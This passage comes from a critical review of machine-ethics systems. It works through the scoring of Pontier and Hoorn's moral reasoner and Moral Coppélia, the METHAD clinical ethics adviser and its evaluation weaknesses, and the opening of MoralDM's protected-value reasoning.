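Pontier and Hoorn kept their scores and added a rule that raises an action's total by 2 if it serves autonomy to the maximum degree. Accepting the religious refusal then scores 1.74, against 0.76 for the alternative. The rule also applies in Experiment 3, where accepting wins without it. Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge that they had to add the rule to fit Experiment 2 and that the other five cases did not need it.

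A bonus of 2 lets a fully autonomous refusal trump any harm, because without the bonus, trying again can lead by at most 1.02. The reasoner therefore handles competent refusal correctly, which is difficult for METHAD, a later medical advisory system. But the bonus applies only when autonomy is rated exactly 1. If the encoder rates the religious patient's autonomy at 0.99, accepting the refusal scores −0.27, and the reasoner recommends trying again.

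This weakness is serious because Pontier and Hoorn themselves question whether any patient is ever fully autonomous. They also ask whether the man in Experiment 2 might be under pressure from a religious leader. If autonomy is always slightly incomplete, the bonus never applies. The reasoner would then advise health-care workers to challenge every refusal of life-saving treatment that is also expected to bring great benefit, which Buchanan and Brock say they must not do.

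The rule can also apply where it should not. Buchanan and Brock accepted the refusal because the decision concerned the patient's own body, but the rule contains no such condition. Suppose the infection is contagious and the patient, with the same settled beliefs, refuses treatment on a crowded ward. The harm now falls on other people, but non-maleficence cannot go below −1, so the bonus still outweighs it. Someone encoding the case could avoid this result by describing the case differently, but only after seeing that the formula would otherwise give the wrong answer.

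Pontier and Hoorn point out that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would have the same encoding as Experiment 2, so the reasoner would grant it, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries. Where it is legal, the patient must usually be suffering without hope of relief. But under the definition of autonomy that Pontier and Hoorn take from the Andersons, severe pain is an internal constraint, so such a patient cannot decide with full autonomy. Unless the person encoding the case also changes the harm score, the reasoner will grant the request of a patient who is not suffering and argue with one who is. Pontier and Hoorn suggest a way out by questioning whether letting a hopelessly suffering person die counts as harm at all. That may well be right, but the person encoding the case would again have to settle the moral question before the program calculated anything.

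### Six out of six

Pontier and Hoorn kept no cases aside for testing, so the match with the ethicists shows only that the model can fit their judgments on these six cases. Four of the six were also used to train MedEthEx. The rule "always accept" would get three of the six right, and "accept if and only if the refusal is fully autonomous" would get five, missing only the patient with the virus. The reasoner gets all six right, using two adjustable weights and a bonus designed for one of the other five cases.

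The reasoner also gets 17 of MedEthEx's 18 cases right. It fails on the case where a patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous, accepting the refusal would do moderate harm, and the patient would lose no benefit. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −0.5 + 0.37 = −0.13 and accepting scores 0.13, so the reasoner accepts. According to the consensus that Pontier and Hoorn started from, any harm is enough to justify trying again in such a case.

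The error comes from the ranking of the weights. Pontier and Hoorn gave autonomy the highest weight because they regarded it as the most important duty, but non-maleficence would have to weigh more to get this case right. The bonus already protects full autonomy, so the weights matter only for partial autonomy, which the ethicists let even moderate harm override. Weights of 1, 1.1 and 0.6, together with the bonus, would give the right answer in all 18 cases.

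Pontier and Hoorn also suggest that the reasoner without its bonus would still have simulated human-like moral reasoning. Perhaps most laypeople would question a refusal of life-saving medicine, they write, and nobody would call them inhuman for it. If so, the bonus makes the reasoner a model of committee-style reasoning rather than the public's. This is quite possibly true, but they did not ask any laypeople. Without such data, their suggestion lets any answer that the ethicists reject count as what ordinary people would say, so the model's one failure cannot count against it.

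Pontier and Hoorn similarly say that some doctors may want to persuade the patient and hold back only because of professional guidelines. They do not object to such guidelines, and they argue that a robot can restrict itself by the same code. Here they want the machine to follow the ethicists in exactly the cases where people are inclined to do otherwise. This aim matches their paper's title, but agreeing with ethicists on six cases is a small part of behaving better than humans do.

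### Two kinds of autonomy

The 2012 reasoner receives a patient's autonomy as a single number. A later version calculates it. Pontier and colleagues follow the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by others, and it consists of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a meaningful choice, which requires adequate information, sufficient cognitive functioning and reflection on one's values. Each of the six components gets a score from 0 to 1, and three formulas combine them:

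- Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection
- Negative autonomy = a weighted sum of physical integrity, mental integrity and privacy
- Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

The components of positive autonomy are multiplied together, so each one is essential. A patient who has excellent judgment but knows nothing about the consequences scores zero. The components of negative autonomy can partly make up for one another. For example, someone under observation in hospital has lost privacy but may still control his body and mind.

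An invented case shows how the formulas can justify coercion. A man with a severe addiction refuses to enter a clinic. If the doctors leave him alone, his negative autonomy is 1, but his scores for information, cognitive functioning and reflection are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so his positive autonomy is 0.2 and his total is 0.2. Compulsory treatment would cut his negative autonomy to 0.6 but raise cognitive functioning and reflection to 0.8 each. His positive autonomy would then be about 0.51 and his total about 0.31, so coercion scores higher. If treatment would raise the two scores only to 0.6, the total would be about 0.17, and leaving him alone would score higher. The result depends on a forecast of how well the treatment will work, which someone has to enter. The formulas also contain no term for time, so the encoder must decide how many weeks of confinement a year of clearer thinking is worth.

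Pontier and colleagues argue that positive autonomy is distinct from beneficence and not just a way to overrule patients for the sake of their health. Their example is a Jehovah's Witness who consciously refuses a blood transfusion. Such a person may have reflected more than most patients and still accept a risk to health for something that matters more to them. The formula can accommodate this choice, provided that whoever scores "reflection" looks at how the patient reached the decision and not at whether the decision is healthy.

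The multiplication has an unwelcome consequence for someone with advanced dementia. If she scores 0 for cognitive functioning, her total autonomy is also 0. Restraining her or reading her letters reduces her negative autonomy but leaves the total at 0, so any protection has to come from the other duties.

The new calculation also fits poorly with the old bonus. A patient with scores of 0.9 for information, cognitive functioning and reflection has a positive autonomy of 0.73. If his negative autonomy is also 0.9, the total is 0.66. Almost nobody would reach the maximum that triggers the bonus in the 2012 rule. The formula that Pontier and colleagues print for the later version is the plain sum, with justice added as the least important duty and no bonus. They say that autonomy takes priority when a patient is fully capable of it, but the formula does not guarantee this.

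The builders tested the twofold version against Dutch court rulings. *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* reports that the system reached the same decision as the judge in "a number of law cases" about medical decisions. Pontier and colleagues add that the judges sometimes put a patient's long-term positive autonomy above short-term self-determination, and that coercion seemed justified in those cases. The system is intended for robots that may need to restrict someone's negative autonomy a little to strengthen their positive autonomy, for instance by pressing a patient to make a healthier choice.

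A judge, unlike a panel of ethicists, applies the law, so agreement with a judge is evidence about what the law requires. Pontier and Hoorn had already found that medical ethics and the law conflict over euthanasia, so a single setting of the system could not follow both on that issue. It also matters who estimated the six components, and whether they had already read the judge's opinion of the patient's competence.

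### Adding self-interest and emotion

Up to this point, the system calculates only how moral an action is. To make it behave more like a person, Pontier and colleagues let two other considerations compete with morality:

ExpectedSatisfaction(action) = *w*ₘ × Morality + *w*ᵤ × ExpectedUtility + *w*ₑ × ExpectedEmotion

ExpectedUtility is how well the action serves the agent's own goals. The third term, expected emotional state affect, measures how close the action would bring the agent to its desired emotions. The agent chooses the action with the highest total.

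The agent calculates the emotional term in two steps. First, it combines its belief about how strongly an action will cause an emotion with its current level of that emotion. Pontier and colleagues give the example of a belief that shoplifting will cause excitement at a level of 0.6. If the agent's current excitement is 0.2 and 30% of a current feeling persists, the expected excitement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. Second, the agent subtracts the gap between the expected and desired levels from 1. If the desired excitement is 0.7, the gap is 0.22 and the result is 0.78. With several emotions, the agent subtracts a weighted sum of the gaps.

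Pontier and colleagues added emotion for two reasons. First, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt had argued that people often use moral reasoning to justify a judgment they have already made. Second, people are more willing to throw a switch in the trolley dilemma than to push a stranger in the footbridge dilemma. A brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues had found that dilemmas like the footbridge engage emotional processing more than dilemmas like the trolley. Pontier and colleagues conclude that a system built purely on the principles of medical ethics cannot simulate human moral decisions.

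### Setting the footbridge apart

The moral part of the system gives the two dilemmas the same scores because each trades one life for five, so any difference in the final choice must come from the emotional term. Suppose that, in both dilemmas, sacrificing the one person scores 0.4 higher on morality than doing nothing, the agent's own goals are not at stake, and morality and emotion each have a weight of 0.5. If throwing the switch scores 0.1 lower on emotion than doing nothing, its weighted total is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 higher, and the agent throws the switch. If pushing the stranger scores 0.5 lower on emotion than doing nothing, its weighted total is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 lower, and the agent does nothing.

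The numbers here are invented. Any numbers will do if they make pushing, but not throwing the switch, feel bad enough to cancel its moral advantage. A modeller who knows how people answer can choose emotional beliefs that meet this condition, and could just as easily choose beliefs that make the agent push the stranger and leave the switch alone. The system therefore reproduces the human pattern but does not predict it. The exercise shows that adding emotion to the sum makes this pattern possible, but so would adding any other term that took different values in the two dilemmas.

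The model's result would be a prediction if the emotional beliefs came from another source. Researchers could ask one group of people how they would feel after each act, put those ratings into the model, and compare its choices with those of a second group who had never given ratings. They could then test the model on new dilemmas with the weights kept fixed.

Pontier and colleagues offer a testable explanation. They argue that distance matters, because the stranger on the bridge is close by while the people on the track are far away. Greene's group had instead suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death is more emotionally salient than the thought of hitting a switch. The two explanations predict different responses when a lever beside you opens a trapdoor under a stranger standing within arm's reach. If nearness is what matters, people should be almost as reluctant to pull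 the lever as to push.

Their nursing example makes the idea less clear. One patient needs help going to the toilet while five others need feeding. Pontier and colleagues say that the trolley answer is to feed the five, but that the footbridge answer would be different if the one patient were your little girl. A daughter is close to her parent however far away she is, while the man on the footbridge is a stranger. A parent who puts a daughter first may also be acting on a special duty to her, which a system could represent as another duty, without any emotional term.

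### Predicting criminal choices

The most serious test of the descriptive side moved from medicine to crime. In 2013, Pontier and two specialists in criminal decision-making and personality, Jean-Louis van Gelder and Reinout de Vries, asked 153 people to imagine themselves in four scenarios and estimate how likely they would be to make the criminal choice. The participants also rated how risky the choice seemed and how bad it made them feel. The researchers also measured Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of interest in wealth and status. It is one of six traits in the HEXACO model of personality.

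Each participant had a simulated counterpart. Perceived risk supplied its expected utility, negative feeling supplied its emotional term, and Honesty-Humility set the weight on morality. The remaining weight went to the rational and emotional terms. (The formula that Pontier and colleagues print for this last step adds the whole remainder to each of the two terms. If morality had a weight of 0.6, the others would then have at least 0.4 each, and the weights would add up to more than 1. A multiplication sign probably belongs where the plus sign is.)

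The researchers tuned the parameters to the first half of the sample and used them to predict the choices of the second half. This is a better test than the six refusals, because the test data played no part in the fitting. The full model also predicted better than restricted versions that used only the moral, only the rational or only the affective factor. A model with more terms can hardly fit the first half worse than a simpler one contained in it, but it can predict the second half worse if the extra terms have merely fitted noise. The full model's success on the second half is therefore decent evidence that all three factors help predict how people answer.

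Pontier and colleagues call the full model's prediction error "relatively low" but give no figure for it or for the restricted versions, so it is unclear how much better the full model did. The natural baseline would be to predict the first half's average answer for everyone in the second half. Even that could produce a low error if most people said they were unlikely to commit the crime.

The design limits the result in other ways. The second half of the sample contained new people but the same four scenarios, so the study did not test whether the parameters carry over to a different temptation. The model's inputs included each participant's own ratings of risk and feeling about the choice it was predicting. It therefore estimated how much a person's fear would count, but did not predict from a description of the situation that the person would be afraid. The answers were also estimates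 of what people would do, made with nothing at stake.

A separate experiment supports the distinction between the rational and emotional terms but challenges the use of fixed weights. In *Rational Misbehavior?*, van Gelder and de Vries gave undergraduates scenarios about illegal downloading and insurance fraud and prompted them to rely on either their thinking or their feelings. The prompt changed whether perceived risk or negative feeling drove the criminal choice. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the two routes are distinct, because the researchers changed which one participants relied on and observed the effect. But it also means that the same person may weigh risk and feeling differently from one moment to the next. Moral Coppélia has no mechanism for shifting its weights in response to such a prompt, so someone would have to reset them by hand.

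The study provides little evidence about the medical half of the system. It used morality as a single factor whose weight varied with a personality trait. The result did not depend on whether autonomy should outrank non-maleficence, or by how much.

### One sum for two jobs

The Morality formula is prescriptive, so its output should be compared with the decisions of ethicists or judges. The ExpectedSatisfaction formula is descriptive. Its highest-scoring action is the one a person with those goals, feelings and traits would be likely to take, which is sometimes fraud. If the system acts on ExpectedSatisfaction, morality becomes one of several influences, and the others can outweigh it.

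In the religious refusal, this can override a duty that was supposed to take priority. With the bonus, accepting the refusal leads by 1.74 − 0.76 = 0.98 on morality. But if the three terms have equal weight, and the robot has its own goal of keeping the patient alive and expects to feel distress if he dies, accepting could be 0.6 worse for its goals and 0.5 worse for its emotions. The combined loss of 1.1 is greater than 0.98, so the robot would argue with the patient. Without the bonus, arguing already scores higher on morality. For the disfiguring growth, the moral difference is only 0.04, so a slight reluctance to have an awkward conversation would be enough to make the robot give up on a depressed patient.

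Pontier and Hoorn saw the conflict in 2012 and proposed resolving it differently for different applications. In a medical decision-support system, they argued, the moral reasoner should always make the final decision. A companion robot or a virtual character could give morality "a bit less weight", because people enjoy characters who are a little naughty and may find perfect ones boring. This is harmless for a character in a game. But a companion robot in a care home may also have to respond when a resident refuses her pills, and it is not obvious why the robot should give her refusal less weight because it is there to entertain her.

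There is a case for including emotion even in a prescriptive system. Pontier and colleagues cite the argument of Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen that agents who follow duties or maximise utility may still need emotional intelligence and an understanding of other minds. A good nurse, for example, notices that a patient is frightened and takes this as a sign that his refusal may not be fully autonomous. She uses his emotion to score the autonomy of his decision before any weighing. In ExpectedSatisfaction, however, the emotion belongs to the agent making the choice and is weighed against the patient's interests. This describes tired and anxious people realistically. To serve as advice, it would need an argument that a robot's simulated comfort should count against a patient's wishes, and Pontier and colleagues do not give one.

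They have in mind a "moral stop button" for future machines, and a companion that might keep a potential offender from committing a crime. Such a companion could use the descriptive formula to estimate what its owner is about to do, and the moral formula alone to decide how to respond. The published model has a single agent and a single sum, so a system that used both formulas would have to keep its model of the owner separate from its own decision rule.

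## METHAD: an adviser trained on clinical ethics committee cases

MedEthEx and the weighted-duty reasoner both started from the case of a patient who refuses treatment. Hospital ethicists also see parents who want a child's chemotherapy stopped, families who demand treatment that will not work, and unconscious patients whose written wishes do not quite fit their situation. METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, was meant to cover this wider range of cases with one program. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) present it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* as a proof of concept from the Technical University of Munich. For each case, it outputs a number showing how strongly it recommends for or against a medical intervention.

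### Whose verdicts to copy

METHAD learns from cases paired with answers, so Meier and colleagues had to choose a source for those answers. They rejected court rulings because judges' decisions depend partly on factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and because law and ethics can differ. They rejected public surveys because each clinical case contains too much detail for a broad survey to convey. They settled on cases of the kind that go to clinical ethics committees, the hospital panels that advise on disputed treatment decisions. They accept that these committees are not morally infallible, but aimed to replicate "as closely as possible" what the committees usually recommend.

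This makes METHAD a committee-style model in the strict sense. It also mixes prescription with description, because a doctor would read its output as advice, but its builders score it on how well it predicts what ethicists would say.

The cases came from seven published collections, because the builders wanted to avoid the local habits of their own hospital's committee. The collections often suggested a solution. When they did not, the ethics team at the builders' institute in Munich supplied the verdict it thought a committee would most likely reach. Meier and colleagues do not report how many of the answers treated as correct came from the team. Agreement with the team's answers shows that the program has learned the team's idea of how a committee decides. That idea may be accurate, but nobody compared it with a real committee's decisions.

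The choice of cases may also have made the task easier. IEAI's *METHAD*, a project description from the Munich institute that funded the work, specifies situations with "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions". Such cases give clean training data, but ethics committees exist largely to handle cases where people disagree about what is permissible.

### What the user enters

A user describes each case with 20 input parameters. The first questions cover the patient's current health and what would probably happen without the intervention. For beneficence, the user enters the expected gain in life expectancy and in quality of life, and how likely each gain is. A slider records whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one. For non-maleficence, the user enters the possible losses, their likelihood and the patient's willingness to take the risk.

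The questions about autonomy follow the order in which doctors normally look for a patient's wishes. The user rates the patient's capacity to decide as full, moderate, marginal or absent, and enters whether the patient is of age. If capacity is impaired, the next source is an advance directive (written instructions for such a situation), rated on how well it fits the present decision. The source after that is a surrogate, usually a relative, rated on how well they know the patient's wishes. If nobody knows them, the recommendation is supposed to rest on benefit and harm alone.

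Several of these entries are moral or clinical judgments. Meier and colleagues point out that outsiders often underestimate how good life with a disability is for the person living it. A doctor who makes that mistake will enter a quality-of-life value that is too low, and no later step in the calculation can correct it.

### How the map produces a number

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of named concepts joined by arrows. Each arrow is weighted by how strongly one concept raises or lowers another. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* explains that "fuzzy" refers to these graded weights. People can draw such a map by hand. One example in that review shows what traditional midwives in southern Mexico regard as the causes of healthy maternity.

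METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, others for principles such as autonomy, and one for the recommendation. At each step, METHAD updates every node by multiplying the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection and adding the results. An S-shaped function then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The process repeats until the values stop changing. The recommendation node's final value ranges from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly for it).

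A small example with invented numbers shows one update. Suppose that three nodes feed the output:

| Node | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Non-maleficence (high when harm is low) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Competent refusal | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.36 |

The products add up to 0.16. With the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), the output is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, so this map recommends treating a competent patient who has refused. If the refusal node were still 0 because its value had not yet arrived, the sum would be 0.52 and the output 0.93. METHAD's own chart for a competent refusal has a similar shape, rising sharply at first because of the medical benefit and then falling as the patient's capacity takes effect.

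The medical ethicists on the team helped choose the concepts and the connections between them. A genetic algorithm found the weights by keeping and recombining the sets of weights whose outputs came closest to the ethicists' answers. Alcaraz and colleagues also used this kind of search.

### Reasons for avoiding pure logic

Meier and colleagues gave two reasons against the logical approach of MedEthEx. First, logical methods work with true and false, while discussions of clinical cases need finer gradations. Second, so many factors interact in a clinical case that a complete set of rules would be long and convoluted.

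The second reason is stronger. MedEthEx needed four clauses for three duties and a single dilemma, and 20 inputs across many kinds of dilemma would need far more. The first reason is weakened by the fact that MedEthEx already used graded scores for harm, benefit and autonomy. Unlike METHAD, though, it did not give graded answers. A METHAD recommendation of 0.55 shows the user that the case is close, whereas a MedEthEx clause is either satisfied or not.

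A deep neural network would have needed far more cases than the team could collect, and nobody could have said what its internal units stood for. In a fuzzy cognitive map, an ethicist can look up the connection from capacity to autonomy and check that it is positive. However, Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis*, warns that weights fitted purely to data may drift away from clinically meaningful relations. A node labelled "autonomy" stays interpretable only as long as its learned connections fit the concept, so someone has to inspect them after every round of training.

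### Leaving out justice

METHAD uses three of the four principles of principlism. It omits justice, the fair distribution of health care, because Meier and colleagues found no agreement on what justice requires. Libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories differ on this, and health systems vary accordingly. Britain's National Health Service relies heavily on quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by their quality), while the United States has traditionally left more to individuals. Countries also issued widely different guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The user must therefore decide separately whether a treatment costs too much.

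In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) consider any such algorithm that omits justice unethical, because social and economic circumstances are closely connected to the other factors in a case. This is too strong for many of METHAD's cases. For example, whether a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion does not depend on a theory of how to distribute resources. But a request for futile treatment in a full intensive-care unit raises the question of who else needs the bed, and METHAD then evaluates only part of the problem.

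Disagreement alone also doesn't fully explain why cost was left out. Ethicists disagree about how to balance autonomy against beneficence too, but the team set those weights from the cases and could have done the same for cost. The likely obstacle is that cases from different health systems would have produced different weights for cost, so the team would have needed a separate version for each country.

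### What 75% agreement is worth

Meier and colleagues used threefold cross-validation on the dataset's 69 cases. They divided the cases into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this so that each part served once as the test set. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten maps for each split and averaged the results. They counted an output of 0.5 or more as approval of the intervention.

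The maps agreed with the ethicists on 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Their output differed from the ethicists' value by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. An output of 0.45 counts as an error when the ethicists' value is 0.6, even though an output of 0.55 counts as correct when their value is 1.0, which is a larger difference.

| Type of case | Cases | Training agreement | Test agreement | Test deviation |
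|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |

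The training figure means little. Unless the team added cases beyond the 69, the genetic algorithm had only 46 cases to learn from (two thirds of 69), fewer than the number of connections it had to adjust.

The test figure is more informative, but Meier and colleagues give no baseline for it. They do not report how many of the 69 answers favoured the intervention, so readers cannot calculate what a program that always recommended the intervention would score. With so few cases, chance alone could also move the result by about ten points in either direction.

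The evaluation also lacks a human comparison. If two hospital committees agreed on only 80% of such cases, 75% would be close to the best any program could do, but if they agreed on 98%, it would be a poor result.

Another problem is that a map could be trained on a case and then tested on a near-duplicate under the procedure Meier and colleagues describe. To increase accuracy, they added copies of the original cases with a single value changed, then shuffled the data and balanced the split by type of case. They mention no step that kept an original and its copies on the same side of the split. With one copy per original and a three-way split, this overlap would occur at least two times in three.

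The copies' effect on the score depends on whether the changed value also changes the right answer. If the answer stays the same, the map can get the copy right because it was fitted to the original, and the 75% is too high. If the answer reverses, the copy is a demanding test, because fitting the original would push the map toward the wrong answer. Meier and colleagues do not report how many copies of each kind there were, or whether the 69 include them. Splitting the data by original case would have removed this uncertainty.

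The team also set the input values for each case while entering the expected answer, so knowing the answer may have influenced the values they chose. A better check would be to have doctors who had not seen the answers set the inputs from the written cases, and then measure how much their inputs and METHAD's recommendations varied.

### The failure on competent refusal

In early runs, METHAD did badly on one type of case, in which a competent patient refuses highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness makes an informed decision to refuse a blood transfusion. Its scores for treating these patients against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' scores. If the ethicists' score were 0.1, METHAD's would have been between 0.4 and 0.7, high enough in some cases to recommend overriding the patient's refusal.

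*Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) explains why the program did not learn that autonomy can override everything else. In the vast majority of training cases, the patient wanted the treatment that was medically best, so autonomy and beneficence supported the same decision. Too few patients refused very beneficial treatment, and those who did usually had religious reasons. When two considerations nearly always agree, a learning algorithm has little basis for determining which one is responsible for the verdict, and it can get nearly all the cases right by putting most of the weight on benefit.

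To fix this, the team added more variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor. In the invented map above, if training changes the weight on competent refusal from −0.4 to −0.8, the sum falls to −0.20 and the output to 0.27, which now favours accepting the refusal. If the patient is only partly competent and the refusal node stands at 0.5, the sum is 0.12 and the output 0.65, which still favours treatment. A map of this kind can therefore express trumping, which Pontier and Hoorn's weighted sum could not do with the scores they used.

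After the additions, METHAD's agreement in testing was highest for refusals, at 92%. The test deviation was 0.18, well below the earlier 0.3 to 0.6, so the evaluation evidently took place after the cases were added. This result is the least independent of the seven because the builders had seen the failure and added cases to correct it, and near-copies of those cases may then have appeared in the test. Agreement on the other 58 cases was about 72%.

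The episode also weakens the argument against logic. Meier and colleagues' example of a logical rule requires doctors to follow the preferences of any patient who is fully capable and of age. METHAD at first failed to learn almost exactly this rule, which a programmer could have written in one line and MedEthEx had learned a version of from four cases. METHAD learned it only when the team changed the mix of examples, so the strength of a patient's right to refuse depended on how often refusals appeared in the data. Retraining also doesn't guarantee that no combination of large benefits and low risks will outweigh a competent refusal. The builders could check by holding capacity and refusal fixed, varying all the other inputs and looking for any output of 0.5 or more.

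A simple fixed rule would have the same trouble as Pontier and Hoorn's bonus when a patient's refusal endangers someone else. Meier discusses a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section that she and her baby may need, and argues that overriding her can be justified to protect a dependent third party but not to protect her own health. Meier and colleagues describe only inputs about the patient, so it is unclear how a user would enter a risk to someone else.

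Giving autonomy more weight may also worsen METHAD's advice when patients demand treatment. Patients have a firm right to refuse treatment but a much weaker right to demand it. If the map uses the same connection for both kinds of preference, training that gives refusals more weight will also give demands more weight. METHAD's agreement on futile treatment was only 60%, which fits this explanation, but nine cases are too few to establish it.

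### Criticisms of the design

The project's website, *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, lists 26 works that comment on the adviser. Coin and Dubljević make the most specific technical criticisms in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (2022). They object that many inputs are subjective, so different users would get different recommendations for the same patient. They also find two sources of bias towards intervention.

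One objection to METHAD is that no output means "undecided", because its threshold counts 0.5 as approval. An output of exactly 0.5 would be rare in practice, but the choice still matters because the usual S-shaped function turns a sum of zero into 0.5. With such a function, METHAD would recommend treatment when the considerations cancel out or the map has no relevant information. Meier and colleagues intend the number to flag borderline cases for closer scrutiny, which helps only if users see it and know which values count as borderline. Sending cases that score from 0.4 to 0.6 to a committee would meet the objection.

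The other alleged source of the bias towards treatment is that METHAD evaluates outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms, and gives less room to duties and character. This explanation is less convincing, since the harms count against treatment. But the early failure on refusals supports the broader worry that outcomes can outweigh a patient's rights.

Coin and Dubljević prefer a model that scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, with zero for missing information. At first, they would let machines decide only when all three scores agree. That would be safer, but such cases seldom need an ethics consultation.

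### Should a program give this advice?

Other critics question the project itself. In *AIgorithmic Ethics*, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022) call METHAD a technically sweet solution to a non-problem, meaning that its builders made it because it was interesting to make. They object that Meier and colleagues never explained why artificial intelligence is the right way to support ethical decisions. Meier has since given the practical reason that committee work is labour-intensive and answers sometimes take a long time. This is a real problem, but METHAD's figures do not show that the tool would solve it. Someone still has to establish the patient's capacity, wishes and prognosis before filling in the 20 inputs, and establishing these may well take longer than weighing them.

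In their reply, *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), METHAD's builders separated objections to how they had developed it from the general question of whether hospitals should use such systems at all. They had never proposed unsupervised use. The original paper suggests using METHAD to train students and to give patients or relatives informal guidance on matters too minor for a committee. It also predicts that machines may one day replace human ethical judgment in some settings, such as emergencies with more decisions than people can handle. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reject that prediction and doubt that a system without human input and oversight would make such decisions fairer, even in an emergency.

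Human oversight may be a limited safeguard. In *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* (2022), the legal scholar Sara Gerke warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of working through a complex decision. The bioethicist Craig Klugman adds that a hospital without a full-time ethicist might buy software because it is cheaper. Such hospitals are also the least able to notice a bad recommendation. At 75% agreement, about one in four recommendations would contradict the ethicists, and the user would not know which ones. Meier says in the same article that the team never intended to build a product for clinical use, and that machine intelligence was not yet sophisticated enough to judge real patients.

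The review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* reports hopes that such systems could give surrogates reliable information, and fears that they would reduce moral decisions to statistical correlations. It concludes that the debate has neglected justice, explicability and how people and machines work together. METHAD's evaluation did not examine how people and machines work together either, because it compared the program with ethicists but never compared doctors who had its advice with doctors who did not.

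No improved version has followed. Meier and colleagues estimated in 2022 that refining the recommendations would take hundreds of new cases, but the website still lists 69 cases and the same scores. In a 2026 article, Meier repeats the 75% figure, notes that a chatbot had trouble with the same kind of refusal, and proposes that an ideal adviser would give a precise number and a verbal justification. Until such systems become much more accurate, Meier would use them for teaching and leave real decisions to people.

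## MoralDM: a reasoner built to match people's majority choices

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a program from Ken Forbus's group at Northwestern University, as a model of how people make moral decisions. It works from explicit logical rules, and its aim is descriptive. Its answer counts as right if it matches what most participants in a psychology experiment chose, whereas METHAD's builders compared its recommendations with the verdicts of ethicists.

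One of MoralDM's test cases comes from Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* (1999). A road-safety scheme saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving its funds to another area would save 200 people there, but the 50 in the first area would die. According to Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues in *MoralDM*, most participants left the funds where they were.

### Protected values

Psychologists explain such answers by protected values, also called sacred values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. Someone with a protected value against causing death will not cause one death to prevent several, and may get angry at the suggestion. Baron and Spranca argued that these values concern acts rather than outcomes. People who hold them therefore pay less attention to how many lives are at stake (quantity insensitivity). They also tend to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller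 harm from action (omission bias).

The link between protected values and inaction does not always hold. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* replicates it and argues that protected values against omissions are rare, because prohibiting an omission means requiring an action, which could create endless obligations. But *Protected Values* reports the opposite pattern for environmental scenarios, where people with protected values preferred action and more often felt obliged to act. A model that always treats a protected value as a reason not to act will therefore be wrong about some people and some topics.

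### How MoralDM reaches a verdict

An experimenter first rewrites the scenario in simplified English. A language program converts the sentences into logical formulas, and the experimenter chooses among the interpretations it offers. Dehghani and colleagues used this program to limit "tailorability", the risk that researchers will encode a case in whatever way makes the model give the right answer. The program could not handle eight of Ritov and Baron's 12 scenarios, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

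The order-of-magnitude module then adds up the consequences of each option. Moving the traffic funds saves 200 people and loses 50, so its utility is 150. Leaving them saves 50 and loses 200, so its utility is −150. The module classifies the two utilities as almost equal or an order of magnitude apart. The parameter *k* sets how large a difference still counts as almost equal, and MoralDM raises *k* when a protected value is involved.

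The first-principles module applies one of three rules:

1. If no protected value is at stake, choose the option with the highest utility.
2. If a protected value is at stake and the utilities are an order of magnitude apart, choose the option with the highest utility.
3. If a protected value is at stake and the utilities are not that far apart, choose the option that does not violate the value.

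MoralDM lists death as a protected value, and Dehghani and colleagues report that the program classifies 150 and −150 as almost equal. The third rule then applies, and MoralDM leaves the funds where they are.

At the same time, the analogy module compares the case with every solved case in memory, using the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that implements the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. According to this theory, people match the relations between things more than the things themselves. In one solved case, another of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. In both this case and the traffic funds case, someone could redirect a resource, save a larger group and cause deaths in a smaller one, even though trucks and funds have little in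 common. The engine pairs the corresponding parts and carries the old decision over, so "do not divert the convoy" becomes "do not move the funds".

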